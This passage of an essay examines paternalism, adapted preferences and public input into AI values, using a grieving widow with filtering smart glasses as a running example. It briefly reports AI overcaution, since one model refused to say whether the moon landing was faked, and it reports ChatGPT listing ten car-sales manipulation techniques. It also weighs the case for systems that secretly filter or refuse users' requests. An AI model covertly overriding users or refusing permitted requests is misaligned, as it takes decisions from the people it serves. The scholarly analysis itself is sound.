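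The economist Amartya Sen used the same idea to argue against measuring wellbeing by satisfaction. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent. The widows were a severely deprived group, and Sen thought they had learned to expect little. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum concluded that societies need a list of things every person should be able to do and be, whatever people say they are content with. Such a list protects people who have learned to ask for too little, but it also means someone else decides what belongs on it.

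Suppose the widow has worn her glasses for six months and says she no longer wants to see photographs of her partner. She may have come to terms with his death, or she may have stopped wanting something the glasses never showed her. Her words would be the same in either case. It would be wrong to dismiss them just because her wishes have adapted, since learning to live without someone is also an adaptation to what is no longer possible. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that people often have good reason to act on adapted preferences, particularly if they would endorse them on reflection. For the widow, that reflection should include seeing the photographs again.

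### Time away, self-binding and trials

A system could ask people for their criteria again after they have spent some time without it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks. The people who left reported slightly higher wellbeing than a comparison group, and weeks after the payments ended they still used the mobile app about a fifth less. Time away had changed how much Facebook they wanted. But absence is an influence too, so the later preference is not necessarily the true one. If the man spent three months away from the system and still scored stimulation at 9, his answer would deserve more weight, though Gauthier's result suggests that some effects can outlast the exposure.

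People can also bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Her precaution was useless if the assistant always obeys the latest request, but if it always obeys the first one, she can never change her mind, even if she has recovered.

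Evidence suggests that people want this kind of help. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people used their phones substantially less when they could set limits on their future screen time. They estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

A limit that expires would respect both of Alice's requests better than a permanent one. She could decide one morning that for the next 30 days her glasses must not generate her late partner's voice after midnight. She could also require a day's delay before any change takes effect, which would block an impulse at three in the morning but not a settled change of mind. Mill argued that nobody can use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, and a setting that she could never undo would be open to a similar objection.

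Trials are another remedy that Mill supports. He defended "experiments of living" in *On Liberty*, and in *Utilitarianism* he held that the best judges of two pleasures are people who know both. The widow could leave the filter on for one week and off for the next, then compare her notes. But the man would learn little about a life of stimulation in one evening, and after three months he would be judging it with altered preferences. Several short trials, with a written record of each, would be better than one long one.

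## When the system overrides a choice for the person's own good

The system has the widow's consent when it enforces a limit she set for herself. It needs some other justification when it overrides her current request because it predicts that she will be better off. Well-meaning people could build a system that does this, and it might often be right about her, so the objection to it must rest on more than its mistakes.

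### Checking a choice and overruling it

An act can be paternalistic even if the person never objects to it. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that someone may not know about an interference and so cannot have consented to it. The widow would be in this position if her glasses filtered in secret.

Soft paternalism permits interference only to find out whether a person is choosing knowingly and voluntarily. In Dworkin's version of Mill's example, a man about to step onto a damaged bridge speaks only Japanese, so nobody there can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to learn whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew about the damage and wanted to cross.

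The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft view in *Harm to Self* (1986). He required stronger evidence that a choice was voluntary when the possible harm was more serious or harder to undo. By that test, the glasses could mute a song for an evening as soon as the widow asked. If she told them at three in the morning to delete every recording of her partner's voice, they should at least wait until later that morning and ask her to confirm.

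Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with a person's means from interfering with their ends. Suppose a man is about to jump out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground. A "weak" paternalist may restrain him, since the jump would defeat his purpose. If he is jumping because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, only a "strong" paternalist, who is willing to overrule people's ends, may restrain him.

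The widow might want to hide reminders of her husband so that she can go back to work by spring. If good evidence showed that hiding them would delay her return, the company would be overriding only her choice of method by refusing. But if she wants never to feel sad about him again, and the company refuses because it thinks grief belongs in a good life, it is overriding her goal. The company could make the second refusal look like the first by saying that she really wants to recover.

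### Sunstein's choice engines

Much of the recent case for paternalism is about the means people use to reach their own goals. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is known for "libertarian paternalism", which steers people towards choices that serve those goals but leaves every option open. A cafeteria does this when it puts the fruit at eye level. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) extends the idea to "choice engines", typically online tools that ask people about themselves and recommend what to choose. AI could make the recommendations much more personal.

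His argument starts with measures that treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people without it. Some households would pay not to receive reports on their energy use, and in one large sample the average person would pay about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. A measure can therefore improve behaviour on average and still leave people worse off, if the people who change didn't need to and the people who needed help only feel ashamed. An engine that could distinguish between these groups could avoid intervening with people who don't need to change.

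The system could also counteract present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to one's future. Sunstein cites a study in which car buyers gave a dollar of future fuel costs, discounted to present value, only as much weight as 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price.

How paternalistic an engine is depends on what it does after making its recommendation. It might label one car "Best For You" and show the others on request. A moderately paternalistic engine would add warnings, extra clicks and questions such as "are you sure you want to?" A highly paternalistic one would forbid the other options or make them very hard to choose. Sunstein generally wants people to keep a high degree of freedom, but he treats this as a presumption that large enough harm to a person's future self could outweigh. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), he adds that the welfare case for bans and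 mandates is stronger when all or most people make mistakes, while freedom-preserving measures often do better when people differ.

People grieve in very different ways, so by Sunstein's own reasoning bans are a poor fit for the widow's case. Grief also lacks the clear errors that make his financial examples persuasive. If two pension funds hold the same investments and one charges more, the more expensive one is worse for everybody. Sunstein would let the law restrict such "dominated" options when they can be clearly identified, but few ways of mourning are worse than another in every respect.

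He also acknowledges that present bias is a mistake only if a person remains the same person over time and ought to count her later welfare along with her present welfare. These assumptions are easy to accept about fuel bills but harder to apply to the widow, because her later self may care about different things, and a system protecting that self's interests would have to decide whose concerns to use.

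Sunstein warns that choice engines could have too little information about individuals, be biased or serve designers who want people's money. When he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car, it listed ten techniques, with remarks about ethics before and after the list. An engine needs information about a person's weaknesses to correct for them, and its owner could use the same information to exploit that person.

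### When overriding is unjustified

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) set a stricter test for AI systems meant to help people. They adapt an example about two friends talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto the downtown train, and his friend pulls him off.

The friend was justified in pulling him off the train because four conditions all held. She knew what he would choose if he were well informed and thinking about his own values. He was missing a fact that would have changed his choice. She had no time to tell him. Pulling him off was a small burden compared with what he stood to lose, whereas stopping the whole train would not have been.

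Paternalism is unjustified if the intervener has misjudged the person's values, if the person is already acting on informed and considered values, if the intervener could have informed them instead, or if the intervention would harm them more than the mistake would. London and Heidari expect justified cases to be rare, partly because people are often overconfident about what others value.

Their mathematical model explains what an override can take away. It gives each option a score for every goal in a person's considered life plan and does not add the scores together. One option beats another only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. If *M* is the set of unbeaten options a person had at the start and *Q′* is everything still open to her after an interference, the interference is permissible only if

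for every *b* in *M*, there is some *b′* in *Q′* with *v(b′)* ≥ *v(b)*,

where *v* is her list of scores and ≥ means "at least as good for every goal". Suppose the widow has two goals tonight.

| Option | Rest | Feeling close to him |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything visible | 2 | 9 |
| Hide only the coat | 6 | 6 |
| Hide every reminder | 9 | 1 |
| Hide every reminder and play loud music | 5 | 1 |

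The system could withdraw the option with loud music, because hiding every reminder in silence is better for rest and no worse for closeness, but it could not withdraw any of the others. A system that added the scores would rank hiding the coat first, with a total of 12 against 11 and 10 for the alternatives, and might remove those alternatives as inferior. But they are the only options in the table that give her a 9 for closeness or a 9 for rest. The model therefore protects a person whose goals can't be measured on a common scale, but it assumes her values are fixed, so it does not cover systems that change what she wants.

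The test gives different results for three versions of the glasses. The first version asks before hiding anything. The widow gets the information and decides, so the glasses override nothing as long as they follow her answer. The question can still pressure her, particularly if the glasses repeat it every hour or word it as "Would you like to feel better?"

In the second version, the glasses filter without telling the widow. This is unjustified even if the company has read her values correctly, because a one-line notice would have let her choose for herself. London and Heidari also count it as deception to steer someone's choice by controlling what she knows. Filtering silently for a short time may be justified. If a message from her partner's mother arrived while the widow was joining a motorway, the glasses could hold it until she had parked and then tell her. London and Heidari give the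 similar example of a car that brakes when its driver is distracted.

In the third version, she asks the glasses to block all sadness and they refuse. She may not realise that the block would also hide her sister's distress, which she would want to see. The glasses have time to explain this, so they should tell her and ask again rather than refuse. If she understands the consequences and the request fits her considered values, refusing for her own good is unjustified.

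The capability approach, on which London and Heidari build, doesn't seem to support the refusal, even though Nussbaum's list of things that everyone should be able to do includes grieving. London and Heidari's minimum protects the freedom to do these things and mostly leaves people to decide whether to use it. A filter that the widow can switch off leaves her free to grieve. She would lose that freedom if a treatment permanently removed her capacity for sadness.

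Declining to provide something is also not always interference. The doctor in Tübingen could say that a higher voltage was outside his professional duty, and a company may decide not to build a filter for sadness. Dworkin discusses a father who doesn't trust his daughter with money and leaves it to another child to spend in her interest. She had no claim to the inheritance, so it is doubtful that he interfered with her liberty. A company that sold the widow a sadness filter and then disabled it whenever her pulse was high would find it much harder to argue that it had not interfered.

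### What she would want if she knew more

The man on the platform would thank his friend, because she did what he would have done himself had he been paying attention. This is the best defence of overriding a choice, since a system that acts on a person's idealised preferences doesn't impose anyone else's values on them.

The law already applies this reasoning to patients who cannot decide for themselves. Under the standard of substituted judgment, a guardian should choose what the patient would have chosen. But in a 2006 review, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only 68% of the time. A system with years of data about the widow might do better than her sister, but first someone has to define exactly what it should predict. Full-information accounts of wellbeing are attempts to define this.

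In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person with a desire repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at the right moments, without anyone praising or blaming her. Desires that survive this process or arise from it are rational. The widow would repeatedly picture a year with the filter and a year without it, and her wish to hide the coat would be rational if she still had it afterwards.

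In Peter Railton's version, from "Facts and Values" (1986), the widow's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she had complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and made no errors in reasoning. This can differ from what the informed widow would want for her own life. She would learn nothing from trying the filter for a week, because she already knows everything, but she might well want the actual widow to try it. In another paper from the same year, Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids.

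Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, extended the idea from one person to humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He meant it as the initial goal of a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world. In his simplest example, Fred wants box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so an AI that served Fred's extrapolated wish would give him box B.

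The full procedure starts from what people want now and works out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". The AI acts only where it estimates that these extrapolated wishes converge, and it needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. The extrapolated wishes also determine how the extrapolation should work, so the programmers' method is only a starting point.

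Yudkowsky named several warning signs that could apply to an individual. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" is how far a person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" is how much explanation she would need before the result made sense to her. If some plausible versions of the informed widow kept the filter and others threw it away, the spread would be too large to justify overriding her.

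### Can one self judge every life?

David Sobel objected in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) that no single self could compare all the lives open to a person. To rank hers, the informed widow would have to know what each is like from the inside. For some lives a description is not enough, but living one life changes how a person experiences the next. In Sobel's example, someone who remembers city life cannot find out what an Amish life is like for a person who knows of no other. The widow could live each life with no memory of the others and recover all the memories at the end, but there is no guarantee that the person who then had them all would be a good judge of any of the lives.

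Connie Rosati developed a related objection in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). How well someone appreciates a life depends on her temperament and values, so the informed self would need traits that nobody could have together. Even if such a self were possible, she would differ so much from the actual widow that it is unclear why her opinion should have authority. She might, for example, find the widow's attachment to a coat as puzzling as a stranger would.

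Another difficulty is how to present the information. J. David Velleman pointed out in 1988 that people can represent the same fact vividly in several ways, and that these can affect their desires differently. A chart of the widow's sleep and a film of her crying could describe the same month, but perhaps only one would make her want the filter. Whoever chooses which to show her partly decides what her informed preference will be.

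The same problem affects choice engines. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) defends them as a way to respect freedom while correcting for missing information and bias. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay written in reply, objects that someone has to decide which departures from the ideal are biases and which are real preferences. When the widow stays up until two with her husband's photographs, a designer could classify this as poor self-control or as something she values more than sleep. Whoever makes that classification sets the criteria for her wellbeing, even though "better informed" sounds like a neutral standard.

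The essay also argues that people who defer to a good adviser for years lose the judgement they would need to notice a bad one. It cites an experiment in which students with ChatGPT did 48% better on practice problems but then 17% worse in an exam without it. Skill at schoolwork is only loosely comparable to judgement about one's own life. In the same experiment, a version of the tool that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss, so the harm may depend on whether a system leaves people some of the work to do themselves.

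Defenders reply that a useful comparison does not require a self who has lived every life. Sobel himself later defended a more modest kind of idealisation in "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009), arguing that better information matters because it gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. The widow could learn what one month with the filter is like without learning what it is to be Amish. This reply is persuasive, but it does little to justify overriding people's choices. Idealised preferences are easiest to predict when a person lacks one specific fact, and in those cases the system can usually just tell her.

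Railton's defenders can argue that the informed self has authority because she starts from the widow's own motives and considers what would be good for the widow as she is. But good advisers also know more than the people they advise, which makes their advice worth hearing, and people still normally decide whether to take it.

Rosati's 1996 remedy was to count idealised wishes only if the actual person, thinking clearly under ordinary conditions, would care about what she would want under ideal conditions. A system could apply a version of this by showing the widow its planned corrections in advance. She might let it discount requests she makes when exhausted, but not her loyalty to her husband. Yudkowsky's rule that people's own wishes should govern the extrapolation has a similar aim. Someone still has to write the first method for working out those wishes, but the widow can check a short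 list of corrections more easily than a prediction about all humanity.

### Pushing back without overriding

Anderson and colleagues want an AI system to be able to disagree with people without taking over their decisions. Users could choose the system's role and overrule it, and it would briefly explain any pushback by citing their stated goals or the evidence. If the widow had said that she wanted to get back to work, the system could point out that she had been late three times after staying up with his generated voice, but it would leave the choice to her.

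The system would look for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress or lost sleep. It might slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wanted a different mode before suggesting outside help. Providers would repeat the tests after every major update and check whether the system agrees with or challenges some groups of users more than others.

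These safeguards fit soft paternalism well, but they would work less well for grief than for many other problems. Distress and lost sleep are ordinary in mourning, so the system could flag the widow for weeks, and it would need a detailed record of her life to do that. She could also overrule the system only if she noticed that it had acted, and she would not see a coat that her glasses had already removed, as she would see an objection in a chat.

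Anderson and colleagues admit that letting people opt in does not remove all paternalism, because defaults and interface framing can steer people too. They want audits of these design choices as well. An audit could show how many people keep a default and how many later regret it, but someone would still have to decide what the default should be.

### Leaving people alone is also a design choice

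In an abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, Sunstein argues that it makes sense to object to particular nudges but not to nudging as such, because nobody can avoid arranging choices in some way. For example, a feed has to show some post first, and a chatbot that never pushes back still responds in some way to a user who hasn't slept for three days.

This weakens the anti-paternalist claim that a company stays neutral if it does nothing. The company chose to do nothing and has to answer for the results. Mills (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, similarly argues that people remain responsible for the influence of systems that arrange choices automatically. But this does not make all interventions equally acceptable. The widow can change a default that she knows about, whereas a secret filter or a flat refusal takes the decision away from her.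 An anti-paternalist can accept that doing nothing isn't neutral and still object to the filter and the refusal.

The argument is also weaker for glasses than for feeds. Someone has to choose the order of posts in a feed, but the widow's hall already looks a certain way without the glasses, and nobody at the company arranged it. Sunstein would say that nature and custom influence people too, and the coat does affect her. But it isn't there to manage her mood, and nobody profits when she looks at it. That is a good reason to leave the filter off until she asks for it.

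In a full simulation the designer would have no such starting point. Someone would have to generate the coat or leave it out, and either way they would be deciding what she should see. An anti-paternalist could not ask the designer to leave her surroundings alone, but could still insist that she know who made those decisions, agree to them beforehand and be able to leave the simulation.

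## When the public sets the criteria and people disagree about the good life

Letting the public decide would give people a share in choosing the settings they will live with, which no company, clinician or well-informed machine can offer on its own. But people disagree about how to live, and some of the goods they disagree about may be impossible to measure on a common scale. Solving one of these problems can still leave the other unsolved.

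### Disagreement and goods with no common scale

Suppose a public panel has to choose the default setting for grief filters, which hide reminders of the dead. One member thinks the filters shorten grief, and another thinks they prolong it. If both care only about how much bereaved people suffer, a good trial could settle their dispute. But if one cares about suffering and the other about loyalty to the dead, they could accept all the trial's results and still want different defaults.

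In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that people pursue many real goods, such as liberty and equality, and that no arrangement could fully achieve all of them, so choosing some means losing others. Raz later gave a more exact account in *The Morality of Freedom*, where he calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

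The widow could spend Sunday alone with her photographs or at lunch with her partner's family, and she thinks neither would be better. We can test whether the two are equal by slightly improving one, such as by making the lunch nicer. If they were equal, the improved option would now be better. If she still can't rank them, they were not equal. A system that scores each Sunday from 0 to 100 cannot record her answer, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

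Critics reply that she may just be unsure which is better. She may be, but a panel of strangers would hardly be surer. If the options are incommensurable, no survey or experiment can discover the correct weight for relief against loyalty, so whoever enters a number in the formula is making a choice. Raz still thought governments could take the good life into account, and that they may help to provide the adequate range of worthwhile options people need to live autonomously. For grief filters, this favours offering several good settings over searching for the best one.

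### Three ways to treat a mourner

Mourning customs show both problems. In 1988 the anthropologist Unni Wikan compared two Muslim communities, one in Bali and one in Cairo. In Bali, people urged the bereaved to laugh and stay calm, because they thought sadness endangered health and could spread to others. In Cairo, people encouraged the bereaved to weep and thought it unhealthy to hold grief back. These communities would want opposite settings for the widow's glasses, but they disagree partly about what grief does to the body, and research could narrow that part of the disagreement.

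Jewish custom gives mourning a different purpose. During shiva, the week after a burial, close relatives stay at home, often with the mirrors covered, and visitors sit with them. By tradition, the visitors wait for the mourner to speak first. Shiva may comfort people, but it also honours the dead and keeps the mourner among others, so it can succeed without raising her mood score.

Other people leave mourners alone. In a study of Britain published in 1965, the anthropologist Geoffrey Gorer found that many bereaved people had no rituals to guide them and grieved in private. Gorer thought this did them harm, but someone who values privacy may want to grieve this way.

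People can also use the same setting for different purposes. Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities avoid the names and images of people who have recently died, and Australian broadcasters show warnings before programmes that include them. If the widow belonged to such a community, she might have her glasses hide her partner's photographs out of respect for him, not to make herself feel better. A designer who looked only at which photographs people hide would not learn their reasons. Customs also vary within these communities, and a member may disagree with those of her own.

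### What a vote can and cannot settle

A public body could try to choose among these approaches by voting. Suppose three groups of equal size rank relief, no interference and shared ritual as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Relief | No interference | Shared ritual |
| B | No interference | Shared ritual | Relief |
| C | Shared ritual | Relief | No interference |

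Groups A and C prefer relief to no interference, groups A and B prefer no interference to shared ritual, and groups B and C prefer shared ritual to relief, each by two to one. Every option therefore loses to one of the others, although each group's ranking is consistent.

If the public votes on two of the options and then chooses between the winner and the third, the third always wins. An official who wanted shared ritual could therefore secure it without casting a vote, by having people choose between relief and no interference first. Relief would win that vote and then lose to shared ritual.

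The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that, with at least three options and at least two voters, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must as well. The group's order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person's ranking may always decide the result.

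The theorem does not rule out voting. A majority can consistently answer a question with two options, such as whether the filter should arrive switched on. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities are also consistent when people place the options on the same line and prefer those nearer to their own ideal. If people were choosing how many days a filter should run before the user is prompted to renew it, the median voter's choice would beat any other. Majority preferences can cycle when people see the options as different in kind, as they may with relief, privacy and ritual.

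Arrow's theorem also assumes that voters supply only rankings. A public body could ask people to rate how strongly they feel, but to add up the ratings it would need to know that one person's 8 out of 10 means as much as another's. The other option is to skip the group ranking and let people use different settings. That works for a filter only one person sees, but less well for shared surroundings or for the limits that apply to every setting.

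### Rawls, Nussbaum and Sen

The philosopher John Rawls would have kept the choice between these approaches out of politics. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that reasonable people in a free society will always hold different religious and philosophical views, so a state should justify its most basic rules with reasons they could all accept. The state can still provide what people need for almost any way of life, such as liberties, opportunities and income. On this view, it could require makers of grief filters to disclose what the filters hide and let people switch them off, but it should not prescribe how long anyone ought to mourn.

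Rawls accepted that such rules would not affect every way of life equally. Shared mourning would become harder to keep up if half the visitors at a shiva had filtered out the dead man's photographs. Rawls was also writing about a society's basic institutions, and people could dispute whether a privately owned AI system is one, however many people use it.

Nussbaum goes further than Rawls in saying what a good life requires. *Women and Human Development* (2000) lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, emotions, practical reason, affiliation and play. She wants every society to bring each person up to a minimum level in all ten, and more of one cannot make up for too little of another. Nobody has to combine the ten into one score, so the approach suits goods with no common scale. It would also give a public body grounds to forbid a popular system that left its users content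 but unable to form attachments. Nussbaum revised her list after discussions with women in India and hopes people of different faiths can endorse it, but she wrote it without a public mandate.

Sen developed the capability approach before Nussbaum and disagrees with her about the list. In "Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason" (2004), he accepted that people need lists for particular purposes. He objected to a single fixed list that theorists draw up without public discussion, partly because discussion can change what people value.

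Sen's own example of the Bengal widows makes this difficult. The widows had learned to expect little, so if officials had asked them which capabilities mattered, they might have left their own health off the list. Sen can reply that people stop accepting deprivation by talking openly and seeing how others live. That is plausible, but it would be harder for people whose glasses controlled how much they saw of other people's lives.

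A society could combine the three views by using public discussion to agree on a minimum and leaving the rest to each person. This fails if a majority votes to lower the minimum, for instance by letting companies filter without telling their users. The losing side could then use Nussbaum's list to argue that the majority was wrong. I think a public process needs some protection of this kind, because people who can't tell what a system hides from them can't participate properly in the next discussion.

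### Choosing a measure with the people it measures

A public body that decides to promote wellbeing still needs a standard for it. In "Well-Being Policy" (2015), the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius argued that, out of respect for persons, a government should not assume that any theory of wellbeing is true. It should promote what the people affected see as good for them, based on their values and not every passing preference. For a hedonist that might be pleasure, and for an Aristotelian, excellence. For the widow, loyalty to her partner would count for more than an urge to mute a song.

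This would let people agree on a policy without agreeing on a theory. It helps less with choosing a default, because a default applies to people with different values before anyone has asked them. It also starts from their values, which a system may already have changed.

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova and the social scientist Mark Fabian apply a similar idea to measurement. Their paper "Democratising Measurement" (2022) starts from the premise that saying someone is doing well both describes and evaluates her life. A measure can therefore be statistically sound and still contain values that the people it measures reject. They recommend that researchers develop measures with those people and the practitioners who work with them. They and their colleagues did this with Turn2us, a British charity, and people who had lived through financial hardship.

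Van der Maden and colleagues likewise note that the right theory of wellbeing may vary with the setting, and they recommend that the people a system affects help design it. A group of bereaved people, counsellors and engineers might reject pulse as a measure and check instead whether the widow can talk about her partner when she wants to.

The evidence for such measures is still limited. The Delft questionnaire did well, but only at one university during a pandemic. Someone also has to choose who joins the group. If its organisers recruit through a bereavement charity, they will mostly hear from people who wanted help.

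### A public constitution for a chatbot

So far, the main experiments in public control of AI have dealt with how chatbots should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes one run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, excluding people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own.

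The researchers then had to turn the votes into principles. Polis sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Suppose group 1 has 80% of the people. A statement supported by everyone in group 1 and half of group 2 has 90% support overall but scores only 0.50. A statement supported by 88% of each group scores 0.77. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have got in, even though it has less support overall.

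*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants choose would govern everyone. That description is partly unfair, since the scoring was meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. But the scoring protects only groups that the software detects. If a religious minority made up 5% of each detected group and all its members objected to a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.90.

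The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two sets overlapped. The public's principles put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The two models performed about equally in language and maths, and human raters saw little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence and the other refused to answer.

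This shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but the researchers had no direct way to measure whether the model follows the public's principles.

The researchers also reported low polarisation, but participants voted on each statement separately and never had to rank them. Groups A, B and C could all agree that an AI should comfort people, respect their privacy and bring them together. All three principles would enter the constitution without revealing the voting cycle. The conflict would return when the widow asked for help, and the model would have to resolve it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model, and that people may agree on a principle but not on how to apply it.

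The researchers made many other decisions. They wrote 21 opening statements and removed duplicates, offensive remarks and proposals that training could not carry out, leaving 275 statements. They also set the cut-off so that the public's constitution contained 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's. They published these choices and their data, so others can check them. But Anthropic had no duty to use the result in its products. In 2024 it added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

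### What OpenAI asked and what it declined

OpenAI compared public opinion with its Model Spec in August 2025. About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries took part. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, and explained the rankings. One of OpenAI's reasoning models then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

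The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it seems. OpenAI chose the questions and used its own model, trained on data about human preferences, to interpret the rules. OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals, and admits that it may have misread what they wanted.

OpenAI adopted some changes but did not adopt two proposals with substantial support, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Participants wanted ChatGPT to write more tailored political content, which OpenAI refused because someone could use it to target voters individually on a large scale. They also wanted ChatGPT to allow erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase reports that OpenAI deferred this proposal for more research and product work, whereas Laukkonen and colleagues say OpenAI rejected both proposals because of risk.

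OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not simply following the survey. Participants judged each reply in isolation, without having to weigh erotica against children's safety or emotional dependence. But seven weeks later Altman announced the erotica plan, and Fortune (2025) reports that he defended it by comparing it with R-rated films. Neither the public, which had supported the feature, nor the wellbeing council, which had opposed it, could make the company follow its advice.

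In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria for good replies to 986 prompts, some written by participants and the rest by the researchers. Many of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary, and another is that it should include the Islamic context.

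To make the criteria easier to use, the researchers also produced a shorter set with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, but they warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. A summary of public opinion can also describe a group better than its individual members. In a later test with 982 people, scores from either set matched the group's average ranking in about 75% of comparisons, but picked the reply that an individual preferred a little over 60% of the time.

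Public opinion also changes. OpenAI had earlier funded teams to test ways of consulting the public on AI, and many of them found that people's views changed often, even from day to day. A vote on how to treat mourners might come out differently a month later, so a public body would need to repeat it.

No one in these trials was asked what makes a life go well. Laukkonen and colleagues want future consultations to cover which abilities AI should help people develop and which ideas of wellbeing should guide trade-offs.

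### Three kinds of pluralism in AI models

A developer could also stop looking for one answer. In 2024 the computer scientist Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three ways a model could reflect different values, and Laukkonen and colleagues summarise them. Suppose the widow asks a chatbot whether she should put her partner's things away.

Under *Overton pluralism*, the chatbot would explain all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Under *steerable pluralism*, it would answer from a perspective she or the service's provider had chosen, such as Orthodox Judaism or a secular view. Under *distributional pluralism*, it would match its answers to the spread of opinion in a population. If 60% of people would tell her to keep his things in sight, the chatbot would give that advice in 60% of its replies.

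Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but an odd way to advise someone, because chance would decide which advice she got. An Overton answer respects her judgement more, though somebody has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

All three are easier to apply to advice than to curation. A chatbot can describe four ways to mourn in one reply, but her glasses either show the coat or hide it. The glasses could be steerable if they let her choose. It would make little sense for them to hide the coat on 40% of evenings because 40% of the public would hide it.

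Current training makes this harder. Sorensen and colleagues found that standard alignment methods can make the range of a model's answers less like the range of people's answers. Training a model on principles chosen by the public doesn't necessarily help. In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, the model trained this way matched American political opinion 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the standard model across the political spectrum. The researchers think this happened because it declined to give an opinion more often.

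Part of the problem is the limited choice that developers give people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the candidate replies people compare are often so alike that training misses important differences in values around the world. For example, someone who values shared mourning can't express that preference by choosing between four versions of the same self-care advice. The project behind the paper generated more varied replies and collected 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries.

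### Many centres of oversight and a market in values

In *Positive Alignment*, published in May 2026, Laukkonen and colleagues propose a system built around disagreement about the good life. They argue that knowledge of the good life is local and dispersed, and that any central attempt to define it ends in paternalism or authoritarianism. They contrast their approach with China's law requiring generative AI to follow core socialist values. In their scheme, companies would supply base models that are easy to adapt, and communities, professional bodies and charities would add their own values. These groups could copy and change a set of values or leave it.

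People could also buy value settings from competing providers. A parent might buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity, while someone else downloads a free-speech module. Governments would define broad outcomes and license private regulators to check them, and auditors would test whether a model followed its advertised values.

Nine of the paper's sixteen authors list an affiliation with Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, seven of them with DeepMind. The paper includes a disclaimer that the views are their own. They write that the market would "shift the alignment burden" away from the companies that build base models. Those companies would keep control of the models but be responsible for fewer of the values. The proposal could still be right, but readers should know that it would benefit these companies.

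It would free groups A, B and C from having to agree on one approach to mourning, so the voting cycle would do no harm. A charity that misunderstood grief would mislead only its own users. But the claim that central rules always end in paternalism is too strong. A rule that every filter must disclose what it hides would apply to everyone without telling anybody how to live.

### Communities and outer limits

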